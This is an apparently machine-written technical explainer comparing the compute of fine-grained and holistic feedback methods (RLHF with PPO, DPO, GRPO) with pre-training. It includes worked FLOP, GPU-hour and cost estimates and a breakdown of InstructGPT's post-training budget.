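# The compute cost of fine-grained feedback for aligning large models, compared with pre-training

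## Feedback granularity and how training compute is counted

Fine-grained feedback methods train AI models on judgements about parts of their answers, such as a sentence, a reasoning step, a few words or a single token. The older method, holistic feedback, uses one judgement of the whole answer. Developers use both to align models, which means making them behave as developers and users intend. Much of the work on fine-grained feedback aims to reduce hallucinations, which are statements not supported by the facts, a source text or an image.

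Such training takes computing power, or compute. How much compute the whole feedback stage uses compared with the much longer training before it is a separate question from how much finer judgements add to that stage or save from it. The stage can use very little compute compared with the earlier training and still need twice as much when the feedback gets finer.

### From pre-training to preferences

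Training a large language model begins with pre-training. The model processes a very large body of text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and an algorithm adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts each next token well. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, which has about 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. A pre-trained model continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. All later training is called post-training.

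*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that much later work builds on. The team hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The contractors then ranked several model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the last stage, the language model answered 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) updated the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. PPO also trains a second model, which estimates the expected reward. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and an answer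 the model generates during it is called a rollout. Training the resulting models, InstructGPT, took a small fraction of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes newer methods, including on-policy distillation and direct alignment algorithms. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model's probabilities serve as feedback on every token. The best-known direct alignment algorithm, direct preference optimization (DPO), learns from stored pairs of better and worse answers and needs neither a reward model nor new rollouts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) keeps the rollouts but replaces PPO's second model with a comparison of several answers to the same prompt. For mathematics and code, developers often replace preferences with a verifiable reward, which is an automatic check of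 the final answer or a set of tests.

### One answer, four judgements

Suppose a photograph shows a woman on a park bench with one brown dog at her feet. A model describes it: "A woman sits on a park bench. Two brown dogs lie at her feet."

A labeller may have to rank two descriptions of an image when one miscounts the dogs and the other mentions a red umbrella that isn't there. Either order is defensible, and the ranking doesn't record why the labeller chose it. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) call this annotation ambiguity in *RLHF-V*. They divide the difference between two ranked answers into the behaviour people prefer, superficial features that happen to accompany it, and random variation in wording. Only the preferred behaviour is worth learning, but a ranking doesn't separate it from the other two.

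Yu and colleagues had labellers correct only the wrong segments of answers to about 1,400 prompts. For example, a labeller changes "Two brown dogs lie" to "One brown dog lies" and leaves the rest unchanged, so the original and corrected answers differ only where the error was. The answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Wrong objects made up 41.2% of the corrections, wrong positions 20.3% and wrong numbers, as in the example, 16.5%.

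If each sentence gets a single true/false mark, the first sentence of the example passes and the second fails because "two" is wrong, even though "brown" and "at her feet" are correct. Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023), in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, accepted this loss of detail. Their annotators marked stretches within sentences as accurate, inaccurate or analysis (with "unsure" as a last resort), and the team then counted a whole sentence as inaccurate if any stretch in it was. They report that partly wrong sentences were infrequent in their data, which limits the loss.

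Scoring each token would mark "Two" and "dogs" as bad and every other token as good. Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TLDR*, trained such a reward model for image descriptions. More than 95% of the tokens in their data are labeled good, so a model that approved every token would be over 95% accurate. They therefore also measure how well the model finds the bad tokens.

The same imbalance appears in text. *BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that hallucinated tokens made up an average of 2.77% (median 1.87%) of each answer to financial questions from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. At that average, a 300-token answer has about eight hallucinated tokens, and a single low score for the answer also penalizes the other 292. At least one answer contained a hallucination in 94.7% of the groups of eight rollouts, so a method that scores only whole answers routinely imposes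 this penalty. Working out which parts of an answer earned or lost the reward is the problem of credit assignment, and finer feedback is an attempt to solve it by identifying those parts directly.

The unit of text that is judged can differ from the unit that receives the reward. Gunjal and colleagues converted their labels for stretches of text into labels for whole sentences. Li and colleagues used an evaluator model to check whole claims against a reference document, then narrowed each false claim to the tokens responsible, such as the figure "11.4%" in a sentence about falling revenue.

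### Density and category

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two senses of "fine-grained". Density is how often feedback is given within an answer, and category is the kind of error the feedback is about.

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model produces one score for the whole answer. The training program assigns that score to the last token and zero to every earlier token, so the reward is sparse. Wu and colleagues use a dense reward, dividing the answer into segments and putting a score on the last token of each. They add the scores with adjustable weights when several reward models score the same token, and at every token they subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model's probabilities.

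Feedback can be fine-grained in one sense but not the other. For long answers to questions, Wu and colleagues trained three reward models: one scores each sub-sentence for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, one scores each sentence for false or unverifiable facts, and one scores the whole answer once, at the end, for missing information. Feedback on missing information is therefore specific in category but as sparse as a ranking. Their experiment on toxic language used a single category but gave a reward after every sentence, based on the change in toxicity that the sentence caused. *FGAIF* (2024), which works with images, uses feedback that is fine-grained in both senses, with separate reward models for invented objects, wrong attributes and wrong relations in each sub-sentence.

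Each added feedback category that gets its own reward model requires training another model and running it over every rollout. Denser feedback, however, can add almost no compute, because one pass over the text can produce many scores. Gunjal and colleagues take a score at the last token of each segment, and Fu and colleagues apply one small output layer to every token. Denser feedback does add compute when the program calls the scorer separately for each segment. Wu and colleagues did this with an outside toxicity classifier, and they describe the extra queries as a drawback of the denser signal.

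### Counting operations

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on floating-point numbers. Most of a language model's parameters are entries in matrices. To process a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum, so it performs two operations per parameter. This forward pass therefore takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters. Running a finished model takes the same amount for each token it reads or writes.

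Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. It requires the derivatives of the error with respect to the parameters, and also with respect to the intermediate values that each layer hands to the next. Each of these calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass, so the backward pass costs 4N and a training token 6N in all. For D training tokens the total is

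C ≈ 6ND.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the rule that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, this gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. A petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that does 10^15 operations a second for a day, is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so the total is about 3,646 petaflop/s-days. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports 3,640 because it uses a parameter count of 174.6 billion.

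The largest omission from the 6ND rule is the part of attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones, whose compute grows with the length of the text. In the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, the ratio of this part to the 2N is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width. For a model of width 4,096, that is 2% at a context of 1,024 tokens and two thirds at 32,768, so 6ND noticeably understates the compute for training on very long chains of reasoning. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) keeps the factor of six and adds terms for sequence length and vocabulary. N should also count only the parameters that a token passes through. In Google's T5 models each token uses half of them, so if N counts them all, the factor drops from six to three.

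In feedback training, each token that a model generates or scores takes 2N FLOPs, and each token that it trains on takes 6N, where N is the number of parameters in whichever model is running. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), a study of training for reasoning, counts compute this way.

### Chip hours and money

Many papers instead report GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they ran. Converting FLOP to GPU-hours requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak the job achieves. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes an Nvidia A100 with a peak of 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, 40% utilisation and a rental price of $1.50 an hour. Under these assumptions, one A100-hour provides about 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP. The table applies the same assumptions to other amounts. Its last row is only a conversion, not an estimate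 of what OpenAI paid.

| Amount of compute | FLOP | Petaflop/s-days | A100-hours | Dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One A100-hour | 4.46 × 10^17 | 0.005 | 1 | 1.50 |
| One petaflop/s-day | 8.64 × 10^19 | 1 | 194 | 290 |
| Pre-training a 4-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens | 7.68 × 10^21 | 89 | 17,200 | 25,800 |
| Pre-training GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3,640 | 704,000 | 1.06 million |

One can also reverse the conversion to find the utilisation. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, describes pre-training a 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took 9.5 days on 512 H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, or about 977,000 GPU-hours in total. The 6ND rule gives 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP for this run, which is 3 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, roughly 30% of an H100's peak.

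FLOP and GPU-hours can rank two methods differently because utilisation depends on the kind of work. A model generates its answer one token at a time, and the chip spends much of that time waiting for memory, whereas in training it processes all the tokens of a stored text together. For example, a method that generates 2 billion tokens and trains on 250 million of them needs 8% fewer FLOP than one that trains on 1 billion stored tokens, at 6N each. But it takes almost three times as many GPU-hours if training runs at 40% utilisation and generation at 10% (an assumed figure). GPU-hours alone also don't show why one run takes longer than another. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, generating the rollouts took 1.58 GPU-hours with Qwen3-8B and 9.93 with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model of nearly the same size. The gap could come from longer answers or slower generation.

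A GPU-hour is also not a fixed amount of compute. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares reinforcement learning for image generators with generating several images and keeping the best, conservatively counts an H100-hour as up to three A100-hours. Prices vary much more. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports 22,514 GPU-hours on consumer RTX 5090 cards for $6,891, or 31 cents an hour. *Olmo 3* assumes $2 for an H100-hour, and *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) reports a price of $14.208 for an hour on the newer B200. At $2 an hour, a run of 5,000 H100-hours would use less than a quarter of Puro-2B's GPU-hours but cost about 45% more.

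Papers also count compute differently. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) calculates petaflop/s-days from 6ND, whereas *Puro-2B* uses measured training time. *Olmo 3* prices its project at $2.75 million, the price of running all 1,024 chips for 56 days, although part of the pre-training used only half of them. FLOP are the fairest unit for comparing algorithms, and dollars for deciding whether a project is affordable, provided that both sides of the comparison use the same prices.

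### What a compute figure leaves out

Published compute figures often cover only successful runs. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) excludes SFT and any jobs that crashed or were cancelled. It includes evaluation, which made up about 29% of the reported workload. For one 0.6-billion-parameter model, evaluation took 410 H100-hours and training took 234. The Olmo team ran each post-training stage several times to find good settings, and lost at least a day of reinforcement learning to instability.

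*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), a paper on hallucinations in code completion, gives an unusually complete account of its compute. It includes all 554 jobs the team submitted, even preliminary runs that did not make it into the paper. These jobs used about 1,100 H100-hours, including about 500 for evaluation. Training on preference pairs took about 14 hours on eight GPUs, or 112 GPU-hours, a tenth of the total. The total excludes the compute used by outside models to generate the training examples, which took roughly 2.5 million requests.

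Some compute is needed only after training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, separate the one-time compute for fine-tuning from the added compute for running the model. One technique they review generates 100 solutions and submits the one that a trained verifier rates highest. Setting it up takes about 0.05% of the compute used for pre-training, but each use then takes some 200 times as much compute as it would without the technique.

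Davidson and colleagues also state that they do not estimate human labour, which is a serious gap for feedback methods. Wu and colleagues paid their workers about $1.65 per example, whether the task was to mark errors or to compare whole answers. At $1.50 per A100-hour and 40% utilisation, that would pay for training a 7-billion-parameter model on nearly 12 million tokens.

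## What one run of preference training computes

Each round of RLHF with PPO makes six calls to four models, according to *ReaL* (2024), a paper on a system for faster RLHF. The models are the language model, the reward model, the value model (which PPO trains alongside the language model) and a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the language model taken after SFT. The count below assumes that all four have N parameters and that each batch of answers is used for one update.

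### PPO in six steps

First, the language model writes the answers, which takes 2N FLOP per token. The reward model then reads each answer and scores it, for another 2N. Third, the reference model reads the same answer, again for 2N, to find the probability it would have given each token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, gives the reward at each token as

reward = score − β log (π / π_ref),

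where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the language model and the reference model assign to the token, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The score is usually zero before the last token, and the penalty discourages odd text that the reward model happens to overrate.

In the fourth step, the value model processes the answer, using 2N of compute, and estimates at every token how much reward is still to come. If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal estimate is the probability that the answer will turn out correct given the text so far (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Unlocking the Critic*). In the simplest setting, the program subtracts the estimate from the final reward to get the token's advantage. For example, if the estimate at some token is 0.6, the advantage is 0.4 when the answer turns out correct and −0.6 when it turns out wrong.

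The fifth step updates the language model, making tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely. PPO limits how much one batch can change these probabilities. The sixth step updates the value model to bring its estimates closer to the rewards the answers earned. Each update takes a forward and a backward pass, or 6N operations per token. With the four earlier steps at 2N each, the total is 20N per answer token. Generation accounts for a tenth of these operations, although it often takes most of the time.

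The total depends on the set-up. Many programs run the language model over its own finished answers once more before the update, which adds 2N. One reason is that the text-generation software and the training software can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch among the main difficulties of such training. Updating four times on the same answers would raise the total from 20N to 56N. A reward model half the size of the language model would save N.

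Finer feedback adds compute at the scoring step. Using three reward models, as Wu and colleagues did for long answers, would raise compute from 20N to 24N even if each were as large as the language model. Compute grows much faster when the scoring model has to generate text instead of only reading it. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), a value model that generated text about roughly 33 segments of each 4,000-token answer took about 2.8 times as much compute as the whole of GRPO.

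### DPO and the missing sampling step

RLHF trains a model to maximize its expected reward minus β times its divergence from the reference model. The expected reward is an average over the current model's answers. These answers change with every update, so the program has to keep sampling new ones.

To avoid this, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to the same problem. The best model gives answer y to prompt x the probability

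π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here r is the reward, and Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Calculating Z(x) is impractical because there are far too many possible answers. Solving the equation for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model, a common assumption about preference data, makes the unknown term disappear. It sets the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l at σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), and it cancels in the subtraction. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that remains, averaged over all pairs:

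loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Before training, the model and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are one and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the better answer by 2 and lowers that of the worse answer by 3, the loss falls to 0.47.

All four probabilities in this formula are for stored answers, which a model can evaluate without generating text, so the loss requires no new answers, reward model or value model. Updating the language model takes 6N per token and running the reference model takes 2N, for a total of 8N. Since the reference model never changes, the program can store its probabilities after the first pass over the data, which reduces each later pass to 6N per token.

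To produce preference pairs for DPO, Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling two answers to every prompt from the reference model and asking people which they prefer, though developers often reuse public collections instead. DPO therefore requires sampling only once, before training, or no new sampling if the developer reuses existing pairs.

### GRPO and the size of the group

The value model is usually about as large as the language model, and it is hard to train when only the last token receives a score. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, which removes the value model. The language model writes a group of answers to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and uses the result as the advantage of every token in that answer.

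If two of eight answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token in a correct answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each token in a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. Gholipour and colleagues call such a group degenerate because it uses its full generation budget but contributes nothing to the update.

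In GRPO, generation, scoring and reference probabilities each take 2N per token and the update takes 6N, for a total of 12N. Published counts range from 8N to 12N. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) leaves out the reward model and counts 10N, or 8N for runs without a reference model either. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also gives 10N, or 12N if a separate pass recomputes the language model's probabilities. *sGPO* (2026) starts from 10N too, but uses 12N to allow for overhead. A total of 12N can therefore describe either a run with a reward model or a run with verifiable rewards and one extra pass.

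### An 8-billion-parameter model

This example assumes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 prompts, with answers of 500 tokens each. For each prompt, PPO samples one answer, GRPO samples eight, and DPO uses a stored pair. Pre-training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule.

| | PPO | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate answers | 2N | – | 2N |
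| Score answers | 2N | – | 2N |
| Reference probabilities | 2N | 2N | 2N |
| Estimate values | 2N | – | – |
| Update language model | 6N | 6N | 6N |
| Update value model | 6N | – | – |
| Total per answer token | 20N | 8N | 12N |
| Answer tokens | 50 million | 100 million | 400 million |
| Total FLOP | 8.0 × 10^18 | 6.4 × 10^18 | 3.8 × 10^19 |
| Share of pre-training | 0.0011% | 0.0009% | 0.0053% |

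All three runs use very little compute compared with pre-training. DPO's compute advantage over PPO looks small here because DPO trains on two answers per prompt, but the table leaves out the compute used before each run. If the model has to write the 100,000 pairs first, that adds 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP and brings DPO's total to 8.0 × 10^18. PPO needs a reward model trained on such pairs. Writing them and training an equally large reward model on them once would bring PPO's total to 1.44 × 10^19, nearly twice DPO's.

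GRPO needs 40% less compute per token than PPO and has the largest total only because it generates more answers per prompt. PPO can also use several answers per prompt. *Unlocking the Critic* used eight, which would bring PPO's total to 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP in this example. But GRPO requires a group of answers, and Lambert notes that developers often run it with far more answers per prompt than PPO. With 64 answers per prompt, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the GRPO run would take 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP, which is still only 0.04% of pre-training compute.

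Model size does not affect the comparison with pre-training when the helper models are as large as the language model. GRPO takes 12N per token and pre-training 6N, so GRPO's compute as a share of pre-training is twice the ratio of answer tokens to pre-training tokens. To reach 10% of pre-training compute, the run has to process 750 billion answer tokens, which is 5% of the 15 trillion pre-training tokens. That is 1.5 billion answers of 500 tokens, or 75 million reasoning chains of 10,000 tokens. An ordinary preference run uses far fewer than 1.5 billion answers, but 75 million reasoning chains is now plausible, since the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the AI company Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks.

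The compute therefore depends mostly on how many answers the model writes and how long they are. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate the number of answers as prompts per batch times answers per prompt times the number of updates. They found that the best number of answers per prompt rises with the compute budget and then levels off. Long prompts also add compute because every model has to process them, so *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts prompt tokens as well as answer tokens. In the example above, a 500-token prompt could nearly double the totals.

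### Why generation uses chips poorly

When a model writes an answer, the chip reloads the model's parameters from memory for every new token. At two bytes per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model occupies 16 gigabytes. An 80-gigabyte A100 reads about 2 × 10^12 bytes a second, so loading the parameters takes 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, 1.6 × 10^10 FLOP, would take 0.05 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed.

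Generating many answers at once helps, because the chip can load the parameters once to produce a token of each answer. But it must also load each answer's own cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens, which grows with the answer's length. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies this repeated loading of parameters and caches as the main limit on generation speed, and reports that rollouts can take 70% of the resources when answers can be up to 16,000 tokens long.

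Two timing breakdowns show the effect. *Unlocking the Critic* includes timings for PPO with a 4-billion-parameter model on eight A100s. Iso, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding*, timed GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips. Both runs used mathematics problems for training.

| Seconds per step | PPO, 4 billion parameters | GRPO, 8 billion parameters |
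|---|---|---|
| Generate answers | 181 | 133.6 |
| Recompute probabilities | 43 | 17.9 |
| Estimate values | 38 | – |
| Update language model | 160 | 31.4 |
| Update value model | 151 | – |
| Other | 6 | 2.4 |
| Whole step | 582 | 185.3 |

The PPO entries are medians, so they do not add up exactly. Neither run had a reward model, and the PPO run also had no reference model. Generating an answer and recomputing its probabilities take about the same number of operations, 2N per token, but generation took four times as long in the PPO run and more than seven times as long in the GRPO run, making up 31% and 72% of the step. In the PPO run, the value model's estimates and update took 189 seconds, a third of the step. GRPO avoids this time because it has no value model.

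The PPO figures also allow a rough check on utilisation. The run processed 3.87 million tokens per step. Dividing the FLOP for each stage by its time on eight chips gives about 7% of the A100's peak for generation and 23% for the language model update. The whole step takes 18N FLOP per token in this set-up and runs at about 19% of peak.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) assume a utilisation of 5–20% for reinforcement learning and 15–35% for pre-training and SFT, but their appendix instead gives 1–10% for reinforcement learning. The PPO run falls near the top of the 5–20% range, and its answers were fairly short, with a limit of 5,120 tokens.

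The assumed utilisation matters when converting FLOP into chip time. If utilisation is 25% in pre-training and 10% in reinforcement learning, a reinforcement learning run that needs 10% as many FLOP as pre-training takes 25% as many GPU-hours. If reinforcement learning utilisation is only 5%, the run takes half as many GPU-hours as pre-training. The run's compute relative to pre-training will therefore usually be several times higher when measured in GPU-hours than in FLOP. At 10% utilisation, the small GRPO run in the example takes about 340 A100-hours.

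### Waiting for the longest answer

Slow memory explains only part of the low utilisation. In a simple training program, generation and training take turns, and the update cannot start until the last answer in the batch is complete. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports one step with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in which half the answers were complete after 10 seconds and 99% after 30 seconds, but the last one took about 123 seconds. For three quarters of the generation time, the chips were working on no more than 1% of the answers.

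The share of time spent on rollouts depends heavily on answer length. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% of step time on a workload with production-style answers and 58% on a version with longer reasoning, and they cite others' measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%. Scoring takes little time. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) calls it negligible because a reward model needs only one forward pass. But the value model's forward pass in the PPO run above took 38 of 582 seconds, which suggests that scoring time is small but not negligible.

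One way to reduce idle time during generation is continuous batching, in which the program starts a new answer as soon as another finishes. In the reinforcement learning for *Olmo 3*, answers averaged 14,628 tokens, with a maximum of about 32,000, so waiting for the longest answer before starting new ones would have wasted up to 54% of the generation compute. Even with continuous batching, the 32-billion-parameter model needed 20 eight-chip machines for generation and eight for training, and the training machines spent 75% of their time waiting for data. The team estimates that generation used about five times as much compute as training for this model, and 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter model. Measured in FLOP, however, training uses more than generation, because an update takes three times as many operations per token.

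Asynchronous training runs both stages at the same time on separate groups of chips. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), an open training system, one group generates answers continuously while the other trains on those already complete, so a slow answer does not hold up the rest. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) also updates the model in the middle of an answer. The generating chips load the new parameters and continue the same answer.

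The reported gains vary a great deal:

| System | Turn-taking | Asynchronous | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MOLT* (2026), 12,000 updates of a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 164.77 hours | 68.55 hours | 2.4 |
| *Frontis-MA1* (2026), one step on machine learning tasks | 97.0 minutes | 50.8 minutes | 1.9 |
| *LoongSage* (2026), one step on mathematics problems | 580.8 seconds | 428.8 seconds | 1.35 |

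The gain depends on how long the chips had been idle. The tasks in *Frontis-MA1* require running the model's code in a test environment, so slow jobs hold up a turn-taking program even after the model has finished writing. Very large systems may gain more. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues lists a 10.7-fold speed-up for a 405-billion-parameter model on 1,024 H100s. But each figure is measured against a different baseline, and only 12 of the 80 methods in the survey have reported results for both how much faster the system ran and how much less generation it needed to learn the same amount.

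Asynchronous training does not reduce the FLOP per token, and some of the answers it trains on come from an older version of the model than the one being updated. If the model learns less from these stale answers, the run needs more updates and loses part of the time it saved. The evidence so far suggests that moderate delays do little harm. *MOLT* reports average accuracies of 48.80% with asynchronous training and 48.91% without, both after 6,000 updates. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared two asynchronous schedules. Immediately sending each update to the generating chips gave about the same final accuracy as generating in large batches, but used less compute, and the best results came from letting training run up to eight updates ahead of generation.

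Speculative decoding speeds up generation. A small draft model proposes a few tokens, and the language model checks them all in one pass, under a rule that leaves the probabilities of its answers unchanged. In the GRPO run in the table of timings, Iso and colleagues cut generation from 133.6 to 87.0 seconds with a draft model that proposed three tokens at a time. The whole step became only 1.35 times faster because the other stages took as long as before. With five or seven tokens at a time, generation was slower than without a draft model because the extra checking took more time than the drafting saved.

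### Memory and low-rank adapters

Memory determines the minimum number of chips a run needs. With the widely used Adam algorithm, a model in training occupies 16 bytes per parameter, according to *Unlocking the Critic*, because the chips hold the parameters, a more precise copy of them, their gradients and running averages from earlier updates. A frozen model occupies two bytes per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore occupies 128 gigabytes in training and 16 gigabytes when frozen.

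PPO trains two models and keeps two frozen, which takes 288 gigabytes of memory. That requires at least four 80-gigabyte chips, before counting intermediate results. GRPO with a reward model needs 160 gigabytes, and DPO needs 144. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the value model's memory and compute among its reasons for choosing GRPO, along with the effort of tuning PPO, though it says PPO can perform comparably when tuned well.

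With low-rank adapters, often called LoRA, the program freezes the model's original parameters and trains only small matrices that it adds to them. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) applies adapters to both the language model and the value model, and leaves out a comparison with full PPO training because of its "extreme cost". If the adapters have 1% as many parameters as the model, the memory for PPO in the example falls from 288 to about 67 gigabytes. It can fall further because the frozen part of the language model is identical to the reference model, so the program can switch the adapters off to get the reference probabilities and does not need a second copy.

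Adapters save much less arithmetic than memory. The backward pass no longer calculates how the frozen parameters should change, but it still passes derivatives back through every layer, so an update takes about 4N instead of 6N. PPO falls from 20N to 16N per token, GRPO from 12N to 10N and DPO from 8N to 6N. Generation takes as long as before. In asynchronous training, adapters also reduce the traffic between the two groups of chips. The system in *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) sends only the updated adapters to the chips that generate answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model with adapters 1% of its size, that would be about 160 megabytes per update instead of 16 gigabytes.

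## Reported post-training budgets as a share of pre-training

The preference runs in the worked example used about 0.001% to 0.04% of pre-training compute. Developers report much larger shares for post-training as a whole, from 1.6% for InstructGPT in 2022 to more than 100% for a coding model in 2026. Most of that growth comes from training models to reason and to carry out long tasks with tools. The part that goes into alignment is probably still small, although developers no longer report it separately.

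### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues report that their largest model (175 billion parameters) took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for the RLHF version. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, so these are 0.13% and 1.6% of pre-training compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate a share of 0.31% for the whole procedure, which is lower than the 1.6% for the RLHF version.

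The two papers give similar figures for supervised fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues multiply about 13,000 examples by 16 passes over the data and by 2,048 tokens, the most text the model can process at once. That makes 426 million tokens, or 0.14% of GPT-3's 300 billion pre-training tokens. The close match suggests that the official figure also assumes full-length examples. The actual examples were much shorter, at roughly 450 tokens for prompt and answer combined, which would lower the share to 0.03%.

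The estimates differ on the reinforcement learning. The run used 256,000 answers. Davidson and colleagues again assume 2,048 tokens per answer, which gives 524 million tokens, or 0.17% of pre-training. But Ouyang and colleagues used PPO-ptx, a variant of PPO that mixes pre-training text into the reinforcement learning. For each answer, the model also trained on eight examples from GPT-3's pre-training data. If each example was 2,048 tokens long, the added text came to 4.2 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pre-training. The total is then 1.57%, so the added text accounts for nearly all of the gap.

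Counting the compute in PPO's six steps explains the rest. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model and a value model with only 6 billion parameters each, partly because larger ones would have greatly increased the compute for PPO. With models this small, PPO takes a little over 10N FLOPs per token instead of 20N. At that rate, 256,000 full-length answers take 11 petaflop/s-days and the pre-training text takes 51, or 62 in total. The real prompts averaged only 166 tokens, so 11 is probably too high, which is consistent with the reported total of 60.

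By this estimate, about 85% of the compute for the RLHF run went into predicting the next token of ordinary text. Learning from the reward model took about 9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.25% of pre-training. Ouyang and colleagues added the ordinary text because their first RLHF models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension, a kind of loss they call an "alignment tax".

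Adding the 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning to the 60 for RLHF would overstate InstructGPT's post-training budget. The 4.9 figure is for a model that went through the example answers 16 times, whereas the RLHF model started from a separate version that went through them twice. Training the reward model adds little compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP for it, counting one answer per prompt, although labellers ranked between four and nine. Even nine answers per prompt would take less than 0.01% of pre-training compute.

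### What the small budget bought

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Pre-training the smaller model took about 27 petaflop/s-days by the 6ND rule, since all sizes of GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. Its RLHF run would have added less than one petaflop/s-day, by the same calculation as above. That is about 3% of its pre-training compute, a larger share than for the big model, because each helper model was more than four times the smaller model's size. The total of about 28 petaflop/s-days is less than a hundredth of the compute GPT-3 took.

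RLHF also reduced hallucinations. On tasks where an answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summarizing a text, InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Rankings of whole answers, together with the example answers, roughly halved the rate. A fair test of finer feedback has to compare it with a model already improved in this way, because a comparison with a pre-trained model would credit finer feedback with gains that rankings of whole answers can also produce.

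Davidson and colleagues express such gains in units of pre-training compute. They take a model trained with compute C, apply a technique and measure the new score. They then estimate the compute C′ that a model of the same family would need to reach this score without the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is

gain = C′ / C.

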